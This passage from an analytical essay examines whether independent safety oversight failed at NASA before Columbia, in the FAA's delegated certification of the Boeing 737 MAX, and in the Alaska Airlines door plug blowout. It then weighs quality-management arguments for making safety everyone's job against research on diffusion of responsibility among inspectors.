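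In July 1999, a short circuit during a launch shut down two of Columbia's engine controllers. Goldin asked a team led by Harry McDonald, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, to examine the Shuttle program. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, McDonald's team reported in March 2000 that cost-cutting was weakening risk management, that some technical areas were staffed only "one-deep", and that people were in danger of accepting risks merely because earlier flights had gone well. The team wanted NASA's safety organization to be an independent oversight body again and "not be simply a 'safety auditor'".

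By early 2000, NASA's leaders accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far, and they announced several hundred new hires at the human space flight centers. Roy Bridges, the director of Kennedy Space Center, had threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff, especially those who worked on safety. A second team drew up a plan for better communication and "a culture of trust and openness", but the safety organization's funding and reporting lines changed little.

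The last of these warnings came in July 2002, six months before Columbia's launch. The task force that proposed giving an independent safety body a third launch key told headquarters that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force was studying how private companies might take over more of the Shuttle program, and it supported some form of that change, so it is unlikely to have been defending NASA's old bureaucracy.

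Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), said the Columbia accident was "not even close" to a case where the problems were visible only in hindsight. He was mostly right about the organization, since reviewers had questioned the safety staff's independence in 1990, 2000 and 2002. But a manager in 1997 could have cited two recent official reviews and argued in good faith that the system was working.

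### In the room in January 2003

The Shuttle's original requirements, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes in *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), did not allow it to shed debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle. Tanks shed foam anyway, and over 22 years managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance matter. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same area of the tank hit one of the boosters. At the readiness review for the next flight, nobody challenged the argument for launching. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the Mission Management Team, the senior group in charge during a flight, looked up that argument and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

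The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that foam broke off the tank 81.7 seconds after Columbia's last launch, then hit the wing. Engineers who had seen the launch film soon began discussing the strike by phone and email, and a Debris Assessment Team formed to assess the damage. The team wanted pictures of the wing taken in orbit, but Shuttle managers declined to request them. The engineers then had to show that the wing was in danger without the images that could have shown it. Thiokol's engineers had complained in 1986 of much the same reversal of the burden of proof.

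Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the piece of foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers had been willing to relocate. In October 2002 the Shuttle program had predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions through the end of 2003. This was the first flight for which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from their California colleagues. Neither they nor the program's managers asked those colleagues for help, and safety staff gave the analysis no extra scrutiny.

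The engineers spent 40 minutes presenting their results to the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during the flight. The Mission Management Team later spent only three minutes on the subject. Safety staff were present in all three groups, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were largely silent.

The Board's main explanation is that safety staff had no capability or resources of their own. A safety officer who doubted the Crater result had no analysts to run a different calculation. In meetings, the officer could either accept the program's analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information. Arguing was harder still because participants in the Mission Management Team felt pressure to speak briefly and only about their own specialty. The Board also heard on the recordings that the chair was hurrying to conclude that the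 flight was not in danger.

A skeptic would not have found much help in NASA's records either. The problem database included only foam strikes formally declared in-flight anomalies, so it understated how often foam hit the orbiter. The list of critical items held 3,233 waivers for components in Criticality 1 and 1R, the most serious categories, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. NASA did have a hazard report on debris strikes, but the Board thought it useless for making decisions.

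It is less clear how much the funding itself discouraged safety staff from speaking up. The Board argued that dependence on the Shuttle program let cost and schedule pressures influence safety discussions "easily and unintentionally". That is plausible given the structure, but the Board's chapter on organizational causes names no safety officer who held back an objection to protect a budget. Safety staff may have believed, like nearly everyone around them, that foam was harmless. Columbia is also the closest thing to a test of whether inviting a safety officer to the Challenger teleconference would have helped, because safety staff were present this time and it made little difference.

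If safety staff shared the general belief, a separate budget alone would not have made them speak up. They would also have needed evidence that the belief was wrong. The Board said that in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to test how well the panels on the wing's leading edge withstood an impact. The Board ran such tests after the accident. NASA could have run them at any time in the previous 22 years, but its safety office had neither the authority to order them nor independent money to pay for them.

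## Who checked the 737 MAX, and whom did they answer to?

NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the programs they checked. The people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX were even less independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. regulator, had to approve the design before airlines could fly it, but Boeing employees handled most of the approval on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose, paid and managed these employees.

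This arrangement, known as delegated certification, makes the MAX an imperfect match for the other cases. Investigators of the two crashes found that the checkers depended on the company they were checking, and that no group at Boeing or the FAA fully covered the hazard. They did not trace the crashes to a safety office that Boeing had closed or shrunk. Boeing's cuts to its quality inspectors matter for the door plug, but inspectors would not have caught the fault behind the crashes, because it was in the design.

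### MCAS and the two crashes

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different place, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. MCAS relied on the airplane's angle to the oncoming air, which it read from only one of the MAX's two sensors. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the airplane crashed. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The pilots' operations manual did not mention MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew faced the same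 fault in the same airplane and landed safely because a third pilot, riding along in the cockpit, told them how to cut power to the stabilizer.

### How Boeing came to approve its own design

The FAA has delegated approvals to qualified people outside the agency for more than 50 years, as U.S. law allows. Other countries' regulators also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. Under the older American system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One former Boeing engineer told The Seattle Times that these engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make.

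In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization program, which it had fully introduced by 2009. Under the program, the FAA delegated authority to a company instead of a person. Boeing could appoint its own authorized representatives, the name then used for engineers who acted for the FAA, and it had about 1,500 of them.

| | Individual designees | Boeing's authorized representatives |
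|---|---|---|
| Employer | A manufacturer, or various clients | Boeing |
| Who appointed them | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who managed their work for the FAA | An FAA contact | Boeing managers |
| Contact with FAA engineers | Regular and direct | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers |

Boeing had to show that the design met each requirement, and the FAA was responsible for the formal finding that it did. The FAA decided which findings to make itself and which to delegate to authorized representatives. It was then supposed to review the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskiest items, before issuing the certificate.

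The FAA intended to delegate certification of familiar, low-risk designs and to stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. On the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the airplane, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included safety documents on MCAS that the agency had at first kept for itself.

The FAA would have struggled to keep many more. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the MAX's approval. It counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. That works out to more than 60 representatives per FAA engineer. Only six of the engineers were senior, and the office had two technical staff for each Boeing program.

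The new program was also meant to reduce the number of questions that representatives put to FAA specialists. Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the FAA only on technical points about an agreed method of showing compliance. The international panel concluded that this restriction kept them from freely sharing their concerns.

The FAA had heard objections before it approved the MAX. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's oversight of such company units often caught minor problems, such as paperwork errors, but missed more serious ones. In February 2017, a month before the approval, three unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find an unsafe design. The unions had an interest in keeping the work with their members, but their warning roughly matched what was happening with MCAS.

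### What the representatives knew

Boeing wanted pilots to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

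Boeing told the House Transportation Committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA by name and described it as new. That may well be true, and the Committee accepted that Boeing had not concealed MCAS from regulators altogether. The dispute is about how much detail Boeing gave the FAA. The international panel found that FAA specialists could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how much authority it had over the stabilizer.

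In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines allowed designers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Two other warnings came even closer to what later happened, but neither reached the FAA. In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and his colleagues largely dismissed the question. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the airplane because MCAS kept activating, a representative asked whether airline pilots could cope. Boeing reviewed the matter, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.

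These engineers did better than NASA's safety staff before Columbia, who had said very little. They asked the right questions, but they asked colleagues who wanted to finish the airplane. No rule required representatives to pass such concerns to the FAA, so a representative could do the job properly by checking each requirement and never tell the regulator that the system seemed dangerous. The Committee conceded that not every reporting failure it documented had violated regulations or guidance.

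The largest gap in oversight opened in March 2016, when the MAX's program manager and chief project engineer approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. It is unclear whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

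The FAA's test pilots in Seattle learned of the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the agency's other offices. Boeing failed to update the certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw the company, and that office learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. More independent representatives might have closed this gap, but so might direct communication between the two FAA offices.

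The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash.

### Pressure from managers

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned workload, schedules and the strain of serving as both Boeing's expert and the FAA's representative.

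Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, preferred to stress that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said the company trained managers in how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. Two leaders of the MAX program also knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

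Only about a third of the representatives seem to have answered. Those with a grievance may have been more willing to reply, while others may have been too worried to. Even so, the figure amounts to about 200 people who felt pressure while doing the government's work. The survey cannot show whether pressure changed any decision about MCAS.

FAA staff reported pressure too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the FAA's certification branch believed that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to take the survey responded, and they did so after the crashes, when the agency was under heavy criticism.

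### Who was responsible for the whole airplane?

Boeing had no single organization for product safety when it designed the MAX. When it announced one in September 2019, it said that teams in several business and operating units had managed product safety until then (Boeing, 2019). It also said that engineers throughout the company would report to its chief engineer, which implies that many had reported to managers in the businesses that built and sold the aircraft.

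The airliner division did have a vice president for safety, security and compliance, Beth Pasztor. She was also the lead administrator of the unit of authorized representatives, which made her responsible both for safety inside the division and for the people who represented the FAA there. Earlier FAA investigations had found Boeing employees defending the company's interests when they were supposed to represent the agency's. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in the unit from advocating for Boeing.

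Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, probably had the broadest view of the design. He approved the MCAS redesign, but the House Transportation Committee concluded that he had not fully understood the system. He was also part of line management, and Boeing gave him restricted stock after the first flight in 2016 for keeping to the schedule. The award does not show that he put the schedule ahead of safety, but he was hardly an independent check on the schedule.

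Nobody at the FAA had a complete view of the certification either. The Committee found that the agency had no central authority overseeing it. The rules made the problem worse. Because Boeing applied to amend a certificate from 1967 instead of seeking a new one, the review could concentrate on the parts that had changed and the areas they affected. According to the international panel, this process did not require Boeing to analyze every interaction across the aircraft. The Shuttle program had narrowed its hazard analysis in a similar way before Columbia.

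MCAS was dangerous mainly because of how it interacted with the rest of the aircraft and the crew. One bad sensor could set off several alarms and cause MCAS to move the stabilizer while the crew was still working out which instrument to believe. An engineer could approve the sensor, the software and the stabilizer separately without noticing this danger.

Requiring a new certificate for the MAX instead of an amended one might not have helped. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who consistently said a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer airplane. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to a Senate committee, arguing that the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid newer safety rules, including those on crew alerts. Boeing had obtained an exception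 from the alert rules, partly because of the cost of complying. The special committee did want future reviews to consider how several changes together affect the crew.

### The defense of delegation

The FAA's defenders could point to an excellent safety record. From 2010 to 2018, U.S. airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in the whole period. During those years the FAA routinely delegated certification work to manufacturers. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

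This is good evidence that delegation does not usually lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence for the program introduced in 2009, because many of the airplanes flying in those years had older designs. The figures also leave out the MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. The FAA grounded two Boeing models developed under the 2009 program, the MAX and the 787.

A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed a steel container around the 787's lithium batteries in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who approved the batteries without an enclosure. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the airplane and then required a steel container. If this account is right, the main problem was that FAA managers could overrule their own engineers, even after an engineer had raised the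 fire risk within the agency. Taking certification work back from Boeing would not have been enough to fix that.

Democratic staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its language is harsh, and it tends to present Boeing's motives in the worst light. But the inspector general and the international panel confirmed its main point, that the FAA did not understand MCAS when it approved the airplane.

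Another explanation puts more weight on the assessment methods than on who did the checking. In September 2019 the NTSB criticized the assumptions behind the safety assessments, particularly those about how pilots respond when several alarms sound at once. It noted that the FAA still did not require manufacturers to use validated methods for testing such assumptions. An FAA engineer using the same guidance might have accepted the assumed four-second response and approved MCAS, as Boeing's representatives did.

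The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash gives this explanation some support. In January 2019 it began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. The draft report found that Boeing had complied with the regulations, and the MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

The international panel was more optimistic about what an informed regulator would have done. It argued that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a special review of MCAS's unusual use of the stabilizer. That review would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The panel's argument seems stronger for 2016, because Boeing already had the evidence against the four-second assumption. But FAA engineers would have needed to see the simulator result, hear the representatives' doubts, and ask whether MCAS was safe, not just whether it complied.

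## Did cutting quality inspectors lead to the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout?

The door plug had a fault that quality inspectors are supposed to find, unlike the design fault behind the MAX crashes. The plug left Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Boeing had announced in 2019 that it would cut up to 900 inspector posts, so it is natural to suspect a link. In an interview for *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024), a former Boeing machinist said that the company "kept cutting safeguards" and that this raised the risk of such an accident.

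The connection between the inspector cuts and the blowout is weaker than it looks. Boeing had reversed much of the plan by 2021 and probably had more inspectors when it built this airplane than when it announced the cuts. No inspector checked the door plug because nobody had recorded opening it.

### The 2019 plan

At the start of 2019, Boeing had just over 3,000 quality inspectors in the Puget Sound region, which includes its Renton and Everett plants. They provided a second check on mechanics' work, signing off that each job had been completed correctly. *Boeing revamps quality control* (Gates, 2019), a Seattle Times report, said Boeing planned to cut about 450 of these posts that year and perhaps as many in 2020. Boeing also told the machinists' union that it would drop thousands of checks. The company said it would move the displaced inspectors to other work.

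Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president of quality, had come from the car industry. He argued that inspection was an unreliable way to get quality. By Boeing's data, inspections were at best 87 percent effective at spotting defects, and he thought everybody had come to depend on the inspector who checked the work. He wanted Boeing to make jobs harder to get wrong and then hold the mechanic responsible for the result.

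Some of this was sensible engineering. Boeing redesigned electrical connectors so that electricians could not join the wrong wires. It developed a wrench that signals when a nut is tight enough, records the result, and tracks whether the mechanic has tightened every nut in the right order. On the 787, a new electronic tool measured the gaps at 120 bolts where the wing meets the body. Inspectors checked the tool's results on every airplane until the data showed few defects, then only periodically. Boeing called such a process "stable" and planned to inspect perhaps one part in 100 or one in 1,000. It said inspectors would still check any operation critical to safety. Defects per airplane had also fallen by 20 percent between 2017 and 2018.

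Boeing wanted to save time too. In its talking points for managers, it said that mechanics who verified their own work would no longer have to wait for an inspector. Short waits add up over thousands of checks per airplane, though Gates reported no figure for the delay on the 737 line.

The International Association of Machinists (IAM), which represents the inspectors, objected to the loss of jobs, but it also distrusted the data. Several inspectors said managers had pressed them to have defects fixed without recording them. Unrecorded defects could make a process look stable, much as NASA's inspection records at Kennedy had made its contractor look nearly flawless. In December 2018 the FAA confirmed one such complaint, that employees at the Everett plant had reworked wiring after inspectors gave it final approval, without recording the work. Gonzalez-Beltran said such cases were isolated.

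Inspectors also pointed to an internal audit, which *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* (Gates, 2019) describes. In the last three months of 2018, auditors watched mechanics do 1,200 of about 60,000 electrical grounding jobs on the 747, 767 and 777. Poor grounding can cause a fire or an explosion if lightning strikes the airplane. The mechanics did 93 percent of the sampled jobs correctly, short of the required 95 percent. If the sample was typical, mechanics got about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs wrong.

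Boeing replied that the audit had worked as designed because it had found the shortfall. Inspectors now had to check all such jobs again until ten airplanes in a row met the standard. Boeing also said that later checks would catch any remaining problems. That is a fair defense of sampling, but it relies on later inspections, and Boeing was planning to remove thousands of inspections. The audit did not cover the 737.

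### How many inspectors did Boeing actually cut?

The figure of 900 comes from the plan, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the inspectors who lost their jobs. In May 2021 the IAM announced that Boeing was reinstating important inspections and had recalled "many of our laid-off inspectors". According to a news report from the same month, reproduced in the blog post *Boeing Still Can't Build Planes, Part 4⁹*, Boeing had laid off as many as 900 inspectors in 2019 and recalled at least some. But a union spokeswoman could not tell the reporter how many had been laid off or recalled.

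After the blowout, Boeing said that it "did not reduce these (900) inspector roles" and had reinstated any checks it had removed under the plan (Gates, 2024, *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*). This is hard to reconcile with the union's statement. Some of the recalled inspectors may have lost their jobs in the pandemic layoffs rather than under the plan, but this is a guess.

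The evidence that Boeing removed checks is better. By the union's count, inspections on each 737 MAX fell from 14,300 to about 11,000 between 2017 and 2019. In April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee review the removals and take objections straight to the FAA. The committee filed four complaints in late 2020, covering ten cases. In May 2021 the FAA found that Boeing had broken the rules in all ten. In some, Boeing had given inspection authority to production workers who lacked the right training or certification. The union said the FAA had effectively directed Boeing to restore the checks, and Tully concluded that the program had more or less ended that year.

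By January 2024 Boeing had about 3,600 inspectors, 20 percent more than its peak before the pandemic. It was also building fewer 737s, about 30 to 38 a month compared with 52 before 2018, so it probably had more inspectors per airplane than before. These figures do not show how many inspectors worked at Renton, or how good they were. A Boeing spokesperson told Tully that the company had lost a lot of institutional knowledge and that the loss was "especially acute in quality compliance". In September 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) still had questions about the qualifications and independence of the people inspecting Boeing's work.

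### September 2023 in Renton

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. The plug rests against 12 stops that keep cabin pressure from pushing it out. It can clear them only by sliding upward, which four bolts prevent. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had installed all four bolts before the fuselage reached Renton on 31 August 2023.

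The next day, Boeing workers found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. Spirit had contractors at Renton to fix such problems, and on 6 September two of them recorded that they had removed and replaced the rivets. Boeing's quality staff noted the same day that the rivets were "just painted over". Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, and Boeing rejected that as well. The checks had worked up to this point, and quality staff had a record of what to inspect.

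Replacing the rivets required opening the plug and removing the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever workers disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. The record cancels the earlier approval and lists the steps for restoring the installation, including a new inspection. Without one, Boeing's production system would still show the plug as finished.

On 17 September, someone noted in the system managers used to track problems that if the job needed a removal, a record had to be written first. According to The Spokesman-Review, the managers were trying to work out whether they could just open the plug or had to remove it, and concluded that total removal would require a record. That suggests they misunderstood Boeing's rules, which also required a record for opening the plug.

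Somebody opened the plug on the morning of 18 September. The door team's most experienced member, who had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years and usually did this job, was on leave that day and the next. Four less experienced members who were interviewed had never opened a plug. One of them, a team lead, recalled telling the door manager that the job needed special tools and that he did not have them.

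Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no one from the door team was on duty. A photograph that employees texted to each other at about 6:39 p.m. shows the plug closed, with bolts missing from the three visible locations. The fourth is hidden. Workers then covered the plug with insulation and an interior panel.

The NTSB never found out who opened or closed the plug. In June 2024 a Boeing vice president told reporters that a "move crew", which prepares airplanes to leave the factory, had closed it. At an NTSB hearing that August, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had done it.

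No one created a removal record for the plug. Alaska Airlines received the airplane about three months before the accident. The plug moved upward by fractions of an inch over many flights until it cleared the stops on 5 January 2024.

### What the NTSB blamed

In its probable cause, the NTSB named failures in guidance, training and oversight. Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Even Boeing executives found it unwieldy. The company revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, often adding text to clear up earlier confusion, but workers still failed to create records. These problems began years before the 2019 plan.

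Door workers learned mostly by watching experienced colleagues. Boeing had no list of tasks they needed to master and kept no record of what they had learned. They also had little chance to practice on plugs. Workers at Renton had recorded opening plugs on only six airplanes between the start of 2022 and this airplane's arrival.

The workforce had also become much less experienced. Boeing slowed 737 production after the MAX crashes, and many veterans left during the pandemic. When production picked up in 2022, the company hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience fell from about half to 25 or 30 percent in the decade to 2024. The NTSB criticized Boeing for not assessing and preparing for the risks of this change, a step known as management of change.

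Boeing had a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding, assessing and reducing hazards. It had been running since June 2021 but had not fully reached the 737 production line. None of the 15 production workers and front-line managers whom the NTSB asked could explain what it was. In June 2023 Boeing used the system to begin reviewing the risks of removing parts, which was the right subject, but the review was unfinished when the plug blew out.

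The FAA had five inspectors assigned to 737 production. In the year to September 2023, its audits at Renton produced 68 alleged violations, but none cited the instruction on removals. The agency had handled 16 compliance cases involving that instruction since 2018, some of which Boeing had reported itself. It usually destroyed such records after five years, which made it harder to see that the problem recurred.

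The evidence on production pressure is mixed. Koenig and Grantham-Philips (2024) reported that Boeing workers felt pressure to work too fast and said the company had asked them to do jobs they weren't qualified for. In the NTSB's final report, most of the production staff who mentioned pressure did not consider it undue, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. A long work stoppage at Boeing kept the agency from surveying more people, and it concluded that it could not assess whether there had been harmful pressure.

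None of the NTSB's 35 findings concerns the number of Boeing's quality inspectors, and the probable cause doesn't mention it. None of the 19 new recommendations is for Boeing to hire more inspectors. According to one finding, no one inspected the closed plug because the record was missing.

### How much do the cuts explain?

The cuts probably explain little of this accident. Extra inspectors would have worked from the same records, which gave them no reason to check the plug. Boeing's quality staff had already caught the painted-over rivets, so they were able to reject bad work in that part of the fuselage when they knew about it.

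The best evidence for the other side comes from 20 September, the day after somebody closed the plug. An inspector gave final approval to a work order that covered the area around it. The order called for a check of the fuselage for problems such as open holes before the insulation went in, and workers had done that check on 1 September, before anyone opened the plug. The inspector told the NTSB that she had confirmed the signatures for the rivet repair and had not looked at the airplane. Boeing's review found that she should have repeated the inspections. To do so, she would have had to insist on removing the interior panel, which was already in place.

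The same inspector said Boeing should have assigned an inspector earlier, when it created the order to repair the rivets, to find out whether the job needed a removal record. The NTSB also thought that if workers had correctly marked the unfinished steps in the insulation order, somebody might have reinspected the area and seen the missing bolts.

An inspector with less work might have been more likely to do these things. But there is no finding that the inspectors were overloaded, and a larger staff could also check signatures instead of the airplane. At Thiokol, too, a quality representative had approved O-ring tests that nobody had run.

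The 2019 plan may also have done harm that outlasted it. If managers wanted fewer recorded defects to justify fewer inspections, they may have taught workers to fix defects without recording them. The unrecorded rework that the FAA confirmed in 2018 resembles what happened to the plug. But that case came from Everett, and the trouble with removal records went back at least to 2013, about four years before Gonzalez-Beltran arrived. At Renton, managers had written down that the job might need a record, which looks more like confusion than concealment.

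Losing experienced mechanics seems to have mattered more than losing inspectors. The man who knew how to open a plug said he normally created the record himself. If he had been at work, or if Boeing had trained several others to do his job, an inspector would probably have received the record and checked the bolts.

After the accident, airlines inspected the plugs on 169 other airplanes of the same model and found the bolts installed on all of them, so this particular mistake was rare. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, warned that the same weaknesses could just as easily have led to other defects. The agency found further errors in the paperwork for this one section of the fuselage.

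Boeing responded with more training and more inspections, including new checks at nine critical points in production. New door workers now have to perform each required task ten times under supervision. Boeing and Spirit also redesigned the plug, adding two devices to hold it in place. Workers cannot install the interior panel unless those devices are engaged. When someone removes the bolts, they hang from cords, so anyone nearby can see that they are not installed. As of May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting the new design in 2026, after FAA certification. Gonzalez-Beltran had argued for this kind of design change in 2019, and it should work even if nobody creates a record of the work.

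## Does making safety everyone's job justify closing the safety office?

Managers who remove a separate safety check are more likely to say that safety is everyone's job than that it has become less important. Boeing made a version of this argument in 2019, when it wanted mechanics to verify their own work. NASA made another version when it put program managers in charge of safety.

Safety is everyone's job, but that is a poor reason to close the safety office. The argument comes from the quality movement in manufacturing, whose founders wanted specialists as well as workers who took responsibility for quality. The argument does justify dropping some checks, mainly where a better design prevents the mistake, or where mistakes are common enough to measure and cheap enough to fix.

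### Where the argument came from

In older factories, workers made the parts and inspectors sorted the good ones from the bad. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who began lecturing to Japanese managers in 1950, thought this was wasteful. According to Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, he summed up this practice as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape". In his 14 points for managers, which the Deming Institute reproduces, he told them to stop depending on inspection and build quality into the product. He ended the list by saying that transforming a company was "everybody's job".

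Boeing managers said similar things long before that list. Shop employees did most of the company's quality checks until the 1940s, according to Boeing's company history (2025). Elwood Kaiser, one of the first managers of the quality department that Boeing set up in 1944, said that "quality cannot be inspected into our airplanes" and that each employee had to put it there. He evidently saw no conflict between this belief and having a quality department. In the 1990s, Boeing adopted lean manufacturing, which treats any step that adds no value for the customer as waste. Inspection has a bad reputation among lean practitioners for that reason, according to Michel Baudin's *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (2012).

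Deming partly accepted the slogan "quality is everyone's responsibility." In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), he granted that quality may be everybody's job, but added that nobody could contribute effectively without rules for action based on statistics. Lean Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) instead suggests he would have rejected the slogan outright as "hogwash!", because managers design the system and workers don't.

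These rules distinguish two sources of trouble. A special cause affects one worker or machine, and the worker can usually correct it. A common cause, such as poor light, unsuitable material or bad instructions, affects everyone, and only managers can remove it. Telling mechanics that safety is their job does little to remove common causes. Most of the failures behind the door plug blowout, such as poor training, were common causes.

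Deming also made exceptions. He accepted that companies might have to inspect every item where safety was at stake, according to Curious Cat. According to Baudin's blog, he also thought mistakes in some work, including a bank's calculations, were "inevitable but intolerable". Daniel Goldin, the NASA administrator who admired Deming, oversaw deep cuts in Shuttle inspections, although the Shuttle was arguably one of these exceptions.

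Armand Feigenbaum, the American engineer who devised total quality control, warned that when quality is everybody's job, it can become nobody's. He wanted a staff that specialized in quality to support everyone else. ASQ, a professional society for quality specialists, says that he campaigned to make quality control a professional discipline while he was one of the society's leaders. A column in Quality Magazine repeats his warning and assigns managers 94 percent of the responsibility for quality, though that figure seems too exact to trust.

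### The best case for dispersing safety staff

The people who do the work often notice a hazard first. Before both Shuttle accidents, engineers, not safety staff, raised the alarm. At Boeing's Renton plant, the mechanic who knew most about door plugs normally created the removal record himself. A company that wants to find hazards should give such people time, training and a way to be heard.

A separate safety office can also damage relations with workers. Deming warned that unreliable inspectors demoralize workers by rejecting good work. Workers who see inspectors as police have a reason to hide problems from them.

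A safety office can also give other staff an excuse to leave safety to it. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports that bystanders were less willing to help when they recognized someone more competent nearby. A design engineer may likewise be less willing to act on a safety problem when there is a safety department down the hall.

Catching mistakes late also costs more, because the company has already paid for most of the work. Deming described a factory where one skilled worker stamped the figures on the dials of instruments made by 100 others. She did this after calibration, so each bad stamp spoiled a nearly finished instrument. Her error rate was steady, so Deming concluded that she could not improve it by trying harder. He thought the manager should either accept the rate or start developing a new way to do the job.

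In another case, Deming calculated that an inspector could check only 60 items a day at the required reliability and lowest cost. After changes to supervision and physical conditions, this workload tripled. The company could get the same reliability with about a third as many inspectors, so a smaller safety staff does not always mean weaker checking.

Managers may also take a risk more seriously if they are responsible for it. NASA's leaders made this argument against central funding in 1990, and Naval Reactors applies the same principle to its engineers.

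These are good reasons to give workers and managers more responsibility. To justify removing the specialists too, a company would have to show that it can do without a separate check, or that people work better without one.

### What happens when people share a check

People tend to do less when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Social Agency as a continuum* links it to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency if others are present, and to social loafing, in which they put less effort into a group task than into the same task alone. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* explores whether diffusion of responsibility might also explain why people ignore e-mails sent to many recipients at once.

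Adding a second inspector does not always help. If two inspectors each find 70 percent of defects and work independently, together they should find 91 percent. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews studies in which this gain disappeared. Pairs watching an autopilot caught no more failures than individuals did. In a study using a simulated chemical plant, people in pairs did so much less checking that the two together verified no more automated decisions than one person alone.

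In those studies, both people had the same duty at the same time. Cymek had people work one after the other instead, searching simulated mammograms for rare targets. In one of her experiments, the second inspector could see the marks from the first inspection.

| | Seconds per image | Targets found, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 |
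| Both inspectors together | 16.0 | 6.1 |

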